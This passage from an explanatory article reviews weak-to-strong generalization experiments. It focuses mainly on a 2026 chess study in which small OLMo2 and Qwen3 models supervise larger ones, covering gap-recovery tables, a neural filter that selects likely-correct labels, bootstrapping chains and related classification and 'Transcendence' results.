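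Burns and colleagues also looked for signs that weak labels bring out knowledge a student model has but doesn't use. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the base model's activations reached 72% on average, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the linear classifier with correct labels, the classifier reached 78%. Training on flawed labels evidently made the correct answers easier to read off the activations. The paper doesn't report a comparable experiment for chess, so it's unclear whether this also happens there, where the output moves got worse for some large students.

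*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of pretraining by testing hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots failed to outperform their supervisors, and weak-to-strong generalization emerged fairly abruptly, only after enough pretraining. Performance also correlated with how much the model represented concepts as directions in its activations.

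Their mathematical argument treats learning as the search for a direction v* that gives the correct answers. If w is the student's current direction and d is its distance from v*, then within a region around v* the training signal pulls the student toward v* with a strength of at least

μ × d² − φ × d

where μ is a positive constant and φ is an upper limit on the bias that the weak labels introduce. This expression is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ. Training on weak labels therefore reliably improves a student that starts inside the region but farther than φ/μ from v*, and the guarantee stops at that distance. A student without pretraining starts so far away that, for the hard concepts in their model, it learns almost nothing even from correct labels.

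Large chess models may be a case where the student starts out closer than φ/μ. They have already learned a good deal of chess in pretraining, while a tiny supervisor's labels are badly biased, so the argument doesn't imply that the student will improve. This is only an analogy, since the mathematical model describes a single direction and not the choice of a chess move. But it shows how the same pretraining can make weak supervision possible and leave a strong student with little to gain from it.

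### Later classification results on open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion on the datasets of the 2023 study and a few more. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models left room for improvement. EleutherAI calculated PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other.

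The confidence loss had a much less clear benefit at this scale. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests of the overall effect gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. EleutherAI estimates that models of these sizes correspond to a part of the 2023 graph where the confidence loss had little effect. The result therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the large improvement OpenAI found for GPT-4.

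Gap recovery can also be modest in classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests text classification on out-of-distribution data, which differs in kind from the usual training data. With direct weak supervision, PGR was 11% when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and 30% when a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. The confidence loss lowered these figures to 0.5% and 18%. The supervisor and the ceiling were only about 4 percentage points apart in accuracy in each pair, so the students trained with direct weak supervision gained 0.4 and 1.4 points over their supervisors.

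The multiple-choice experiments in *Trust Functions* show how much the baseline matters. They used the smallest model in each of two families as the supervisor, without finetuning it first. Averaged over five benchmarks, OLMo2-1B answered 43.1% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-0.6B answered 52.6%. The last two columns below give each student's PGR and the PGR it would have had with no training, both calculated from the published accuracies.

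| Student | Untrained | Trained on weak labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR | PGR with no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 85% | 72% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 96% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 78% |

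The PGR values are very high, but most of each value reflects what the student could do before training. They can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures, because OpenAI's supervisors had trained on correct labels and would have started higher. The useful result is that every student outperformed its untrained version, even though about half of the weak labels were wrong. Training on poor labels therefore doesn't necessarily make a capable student worse, at least on multiple-choice questions.

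OLMo2-7B recovered 48% of the improvement over the untrained model that correct labels would have brought, while OLMo2-13B recovered only 12%. The Qwen students recovered between 76% and 87%, with no steady trend across sizes. A larger student can therefore benefit less from the same supervisor on classification tasks too, so the decline in chess may not be specific to chess.

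## What a 2026 chess experiment on open models found

A 2026 chess experiment tested two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3. Gap recovery fell as student size increased in OLMo2, as in the 2023 study, but not in Qwen3. The larger OLMo2 students recovered a little over a third of the gap between their supervisor and their ceiling, about half the share the smallest one recovered. The largest Qwen3 student recovered almost all of its gap, although its supervisor found the listed move in only 7% of the test puzzles.

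The experiment is part of *Trust Functions*, by Arda Uzunoğlu, Alvin Zhang and Daniel Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University. They mainly wanted to know whether a student learns more when it trains only on the weak labels most likely to be right. For comparison, they also trained students on randomly chosen weak labels, which amounts to direct weak supervision.

### A different kind of chess test

The experiment used pretrained OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion. The smallest model in each family supervised all the students in that family, including a fresh copy of itself.

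Each prompt describes the board directly. It gives the side to move, the castling rights and a few other details, then lists every piece with its square. The models were evidently not used to this format. Without finetuning, they solved 0% of the puzzles and often failed to write a valid move.

The team first trained each supervisor briefly on 10,000 puzzles with correct moves, because its labels would otherwise have been useless. The OLMo2 supervisor then solved 28.5% of the test puzzles and the Qwen3 supervisor solved 6.9%. Each student started from a pretrained model and made one pass through 50,000 puzzles labeled by its supervisor. To measure the ceiling, the team trained the same pretrained model on 50,000 puzzles with ground-truth labels.

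One pass of training in batches of 128 puzzles takes about 390 updates, far fewer than the roughly 7,800 for the chess students in 2023. The team also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA alone probably doesn't explain the high PGR values, since Burns and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments to keep students from copying errors and saw no improvement.

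As in 2023, a model got credit only for the exact move in the puzzle file. But the team tested each model with three decoding settings and reported the best result, which may have raised the accuracies slightly.

### Gap recovery with unfiltered labels

The paper's own measure, "recovery", is the improvement from weak labels divided by the improvement from correct labels, both measured from the untrained model's score. In chess the untrained models scored zero, so recovery is the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling. This measure is generous because a student can score well above zero just by copying its supervisor. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 student that did this perfectly would solve 28.5% of the puzzles against a ceiling of 52.9%, for a recovery of 54% and a PGR of 0.

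The last column below gives PGR, calculated from the published accuracies. The paper doesn't report it.

| Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Strong ceiling | Published recovery | PGR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 28.5% | 34.7% | 37.7% | 92.0% | 67% |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 69.9% | 35% |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 70.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 71.1% | 46% |
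| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% | 96.1% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 74.4% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 91.1% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95.5% | 95% |

Every student outperformed its supervisor, and student accuracy rose with model size in both families. Performance gap recovered (PGR) fell in OLMo2 because the ceiling rose by 15 points between the 1B and 7B models, while the student's accuracy rose by only about 2.

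The resemblance to the 2023 decline depends on OLMo2-1B, a student no larger than its supervisor. Without it, the family has only two students (with PGRs of 35% and 38%), which are too few to establish a trend.

Results also seem to vary by a couple of percentage points between single training runs. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B solved 38.7% of the puzzles after training on 25,000 correct moves but 36.3% after training on 50,000. More correct data should not make a model worse, so random variation between runs probably accounts for much of the difference. If the ceiling were 38.7%, the 4B student's PGR would be 63% instead of 68%.

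### Why the results differ from 2023

The 2026 experiment covers a much narrower range of model sizes than the 2023 study. The largest Qwen3 model has 23 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the largest OLMo2 model has 13 times as many. If the models in each family trained on similar amounts of text, their pretraining compute differs by roughly the same factors. Compute in the 2023 series spanned a factor of ten million. The gaps between the 2026 pairs would probably have counted as small in the 2023 study, where PGR could exceed 40% for such pairs. The 2026 results therefore can't show what happens when the student has a million times its supervisor's compute.

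The supervisors had also learned less than they could have. The OLMo2-1B student beat its supervisor by 6 points although both started from the same pretrained model, so its advantage can't have come from knowing more chess beforehand. The student trained on five times as many puzzles as its supervisor. In the 2023 study, supervisors and students trained on the same number.

One way to allow for this is to replace the supervisor's accuracy with the accuracy the same small model reaches after training on 50,000 correct moves (37.7% for OLMo2-1B and 14.9% for Qwen3-0.6B). The two larger OLMo2 students then have PGRs of −5% and 4%, meaning they played about as well after training on weak labels as the 1B model did after training on correct moves. The four larger Qwen3 students still have PGRs of 89%, 57%, 85% and 93%. These figures somewhat understate the students' gap recovery, because a better-trained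 supervisor would have given them better labels. But they suggest that brief training of the supervisor could account for much of the gap recovery in OLMo2 and only a little of it in Qwen3.

A low ceiling is a better explanation for Qwen3. Trained on correct labels, the 14B model solved only 39.9% of the puzzles. That was less than 4 points above the 4B model and far below OLMo2-7B, which has half the parameters. One short pass through the data may not have been enough to bring out what the larger Qwen3 models could do. If the 14B model's ceiling had been 54.5%, the same as OLMo2-13B's, the same student would have had a PGR of 66%.

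The unfamiliar prompt probably helped too, because the students could learn something even from wrong labels. Qwen3-4B solved 4.0% of the puzzles after training on 5,000 correct moves and 28.4% after training on 10,000. If the supervisor was as accurate on the training puzzles as on the test puzzles, only about 3,450 of its 50,000 labels were right, yet Qwen3-4B solved 27.0% after training on them. It must have learned something from the wrong moves, most likely how to read the list of pieces and write a legal move.

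Students that started at 0% also could not get worse from training on weak labels, unlike the 2023 models, which could already solve puzzles without finetuning.

### Choosing which labels to keep

To select labels, the Johns Hopkins team trained a small network to judge the supervisor's moves. This network, which they call a neural trust function, reads the supervisor's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, and estimates the probability that the move is correct. The procedure has four steps:

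1. The supervisor picks moves for a set of puzzles with known solutions.
2. The small network learns to tell the correct moves from the wrong ones, using the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of each move.
3. The supervisor picks moves for a separate pool of puzzles, and the network scores them.
4. The student trains on the 50,000 moves with the highest scores.

Of the moves the filter kept, 93% were correct for the OLMo2 supervisor and 95% for the Qwen3 supervisor. The filter does more than recognize easy puzzles. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written a move, gave an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), while activations from the end of the move gave 0.96.

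The team compared the filter with a simpler rule, which keeps the moves to which the supervisor itself gave the highest probability:

| Student | Unfiltered | Supervisor's most confident moves | Neural filter | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7% | 37.1% | 37.4% | 37.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6% | 11.5% | 15.5% | 14.9% |
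| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The neural filter improved on unfiltered labels for all eight students. Four Qwen3 students outperformed the same models trained on randomly chosen puzzles with correct labels. The two larger OLMo2 students remained 12 and 13 points below their ceilings, with PGRs of 52% and 50%. After filtering, their labels were almost all correct, so label errors can't explain most of the remaining gap. The filter can only keep puzzles that the supervisor gets right, which leaves out many of the harder ones.

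Filtering by confidence alone helped seven of the eight students, and in OLMo2 it produced most of the neural filter's gain. Both 2026 supervisors were weak, so this agrees with Burns and colleagues' 2023 finding that keeping only confident labels helped when the labels were very poor. Unreliable confidence is unlikely to explain the method's limited success in 2023, because the supervisors' confidence was typically well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often they were right. A more likely reason is that discarding most of the labels left the student with a much smaller training set. The Johns Hopkins team drew from a larger pool, so its students always had 50,000 puzzles.

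Choosing labels by the confidence the supervisor gave in words worked less well. Four of the five Qwen3 students did worse with these labels than with unfiltered ones.

### How many correct labels the filter needs

The filter must be trained on correct labels, and its best-performing version used 50,000 of them. Anyone with that many could train the strong model on them directly, so the filter is more useful if it works with fewer. There is some evidence that it does. With only 1,000 labeled puzzles it had an AUC of 0.84, while Qwen3-4B solved just 1.6% of the test puzzles after training on 1,000 correct moves. However, the team doesn't report how well chess students do with labels from a filter trained on so few puzzles, and training the supervisor took another 10,000 correct moves.

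Correct labels from a different kind of task would help little. When the team trained a filter on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The filter's published scores are also hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 supervisor's reported accuracy of 6.9%. The Brier score measures the average squared error of probability estimates, so lower is better. If 6.9% of the supervisor's moves were right, a filter that gave every move a 6.9% chance would score 0.064. The trained filter did worse, scoring 0.113, even though it separated right moves from wrong ones well and its probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. These results are consistent only if the supervisor was right considerably more often on the puzzles used to evaluate the filter. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so some caution is warranted about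 both the 6.9% figure and the PGR values that depend on it.

### What the filter selected

The puzzles the filter kept had lower difficulty ratings than the pool as a whole. To test whether this explained the improvement, the team trained students on randomly chosen weak labels with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set. Compared with training on unfiltered labels, the 1.7B and 4B students scored about 3 points higher, but the 8B student scored 1 point lower and the 14B student 2 points lower. Easier puzzles therefore can't explain why filtering helped the larger students.

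The team also kept the filter's puzzles but replaced every label with the listed move. Qwen3-14B then solved 43.6% of the test puzzles, compared with its supposed ceiling of 39.9% after training on random puzzles with correct labels. The choice of puzzles thus accounted for most of the 14B student's lead over that ceiling, which was not the highest accuracy the model could reach with 50,000 correct moves.

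The reason these puzzles were better to learn from is less clear. The team found that the puzzles pushed the student's predictions in more similar directions than randomly chosen ones did. That might make a short training run more efficient, but it doesn't show what the puzzles had in common.

### Good moves that count as wrong

About 2,400 of the 50,000 moves (4.7%) that the filter kept for the Qwen3 supervisor differed from the moves listed in the puzzle file. The team used the chess engine Stockfish to compare them with the listed moves. Many were about as good, and the engine often rated them higher. According to the paper, 66.1% of retained moves lead to a winning checkmate, but this figure apparently covers only the moves that didn't match.

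The paper's sample prompt shows how a good move can count as wrong. Black moves the queen from e5 to e1 with check, and White can only block by putting the queen on f1. Black can then checkmate by capturing it with either the queen or the rook. A puzzle that began after White's block would have two correct answers, but an exact-match test would accept only the listed one.

It is harder to explain how a move could be better than the listed solution, because Lichess chooses positions with one clearly best move. The engine's handling of forced checkmates may explain these results. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, which has to be converted before it can be compared with an ordinary advantage. The paper's description of the check gives neither the conversion nor the search depth. The evidence that some unlisted moves are equally good is therefore stronger than the evidence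 that some are better.

Exact matching probably understates the accuracy of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, both in this experiment and in the 2023 study. If it understates one model's accuracy more than the others', PGR changes. A ceiling model trains on the listed moves, so it might learn which of two checkmates the file tends to list, while a student trained on weak labels might not. In an invented example, measured accuracies of 20% for the supervisor, 30% for the student and 50% for the ceiling give a PGR of 33%. If counting unlisted good moves added 2 percentage points to the supervisor and the ceiling but 4 to the student, PGR would rise to 40%.

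The effect may be small in practice. Stockfish checked only moves that the filter had judged likely to be correct, and a weak model's ordinary mistakes are probably much worse. Replacing the unlisted moves with the listed ones lowered the accuracy of all four larger Qwen3 students by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The team takes this as a sign that the unlisted moves were useful to learn from, but differences this small could also come from chance in training.

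### A chain of five models

The team also tested bootstrapping, which had clearly helped large chess students in 2023. It used all five Qwen3 sizes in order, with each student labeling puzzles for the next:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, direct from the 0.6B supervisor | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered, through the chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
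| Filtered, direct from the 0.6B supervisor | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered, through the chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Without the filter, the chain added only 1 point for the 14B student, because the direct student was already within 2 points of the ceiling. The chain helped most at 4B, where direct supervision had recovered the smallest share of the gap of the three students. This fits Burns and colleagues' view that bootstrapping helps when direct supervision works poorly across large gaps. OLMo2 would have been a better test, since its larger students had much more left to recover, but the team reports a chain only for Qwen3.

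The 1-point gain probably isn't due to chance in which puzzles were tested. In the team's significance tests, a 1-point difference between two versions of the 8B student had a p-value of 0.0015. But those tests don't account for variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as the gain.

With the filter, the chain raised the 14B student from 44.1% to 48.2%, about 8 points above the model trained on correct labels for random puzzles. Part of the gain came from using a larger supervisor, since the student reached 46.1% when Qwen3-8B supervised it directly, with filtering but without the earlier steps.

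The filtered chain depends more on ground-truth labels than the 2023 chain, in which only the first model needed them. The Johns Hopkins team trained new filters along the chain, which requires ground-truth labels for the intermediate models' moves too. The 48.2% figure is therefore good evidence that selection and bootstrapping work well together, but weaker evidence that a chain can work without ground-truth labels.

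### Many weak players instead of one supervisor

Few other researchers seem to have tested weak-to-strong generalization in chess. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) describes a chess setup with GPT-4-family models but gives no chess accuracies. Its findings closely follow those of the 2023 paper, including the median PGR figures for the confidence loss. The 2024 paper doesn't provide independent evidence about chess.

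In a related experiment, described in *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small models from scratch to predict the next move in Lichess games by many weak players. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature close to 0, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players in its training data.

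These models had no earlier pretraining to draw on, so their advantage must have come from combining the players' moves. If k players contribute equally, a model that imitates them perfectly gives move y in position x the probability

f(y | x) = (1/k) × (f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x))

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i makes that move. A model that samples from this average can't beat the best player, because its expected result is the average of theirs. At a very low temperature it instead plays the most probable move every time, which works like a majority vote.

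For example, suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and make the same mistake the other 60%, but no two players share a mistake. Averaged across the players, the best move has 40% and each mistake has 20%. At low temperature, a model trained on all three therefore always plays the best move, while a model trained on just one would always make that player's mistake.

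The supervisor in the 2023 chess experiment is like that one player. Its labels showed only its favorite moves, so they didn't include a 40% preference for the best move if it favored another. To correct a mistake that the supervisor repeated in similar positions, a student had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low temperature can correct a single player whose mistakes are completely random, but small language models are unlikely to make mistakes of that kind. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 shows that having many sources may not be enough either, since a majority vote preserves any mistake that most players make. The researchers suggest that stronger players' choices are less varied, and they found less variety in that dataset's moves in common positions.

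Several small supervisors might provide better chess labels than one if they make different mistakes. The Johns Hopkins team tried a version of this on multiple-choice questions by keeping only the answers on which two weak models agreed. Five of the eight students did better than with unfiltered labels, but the three largest Qwen3 students did slightly worse. The team doesn't report trying this on chess.
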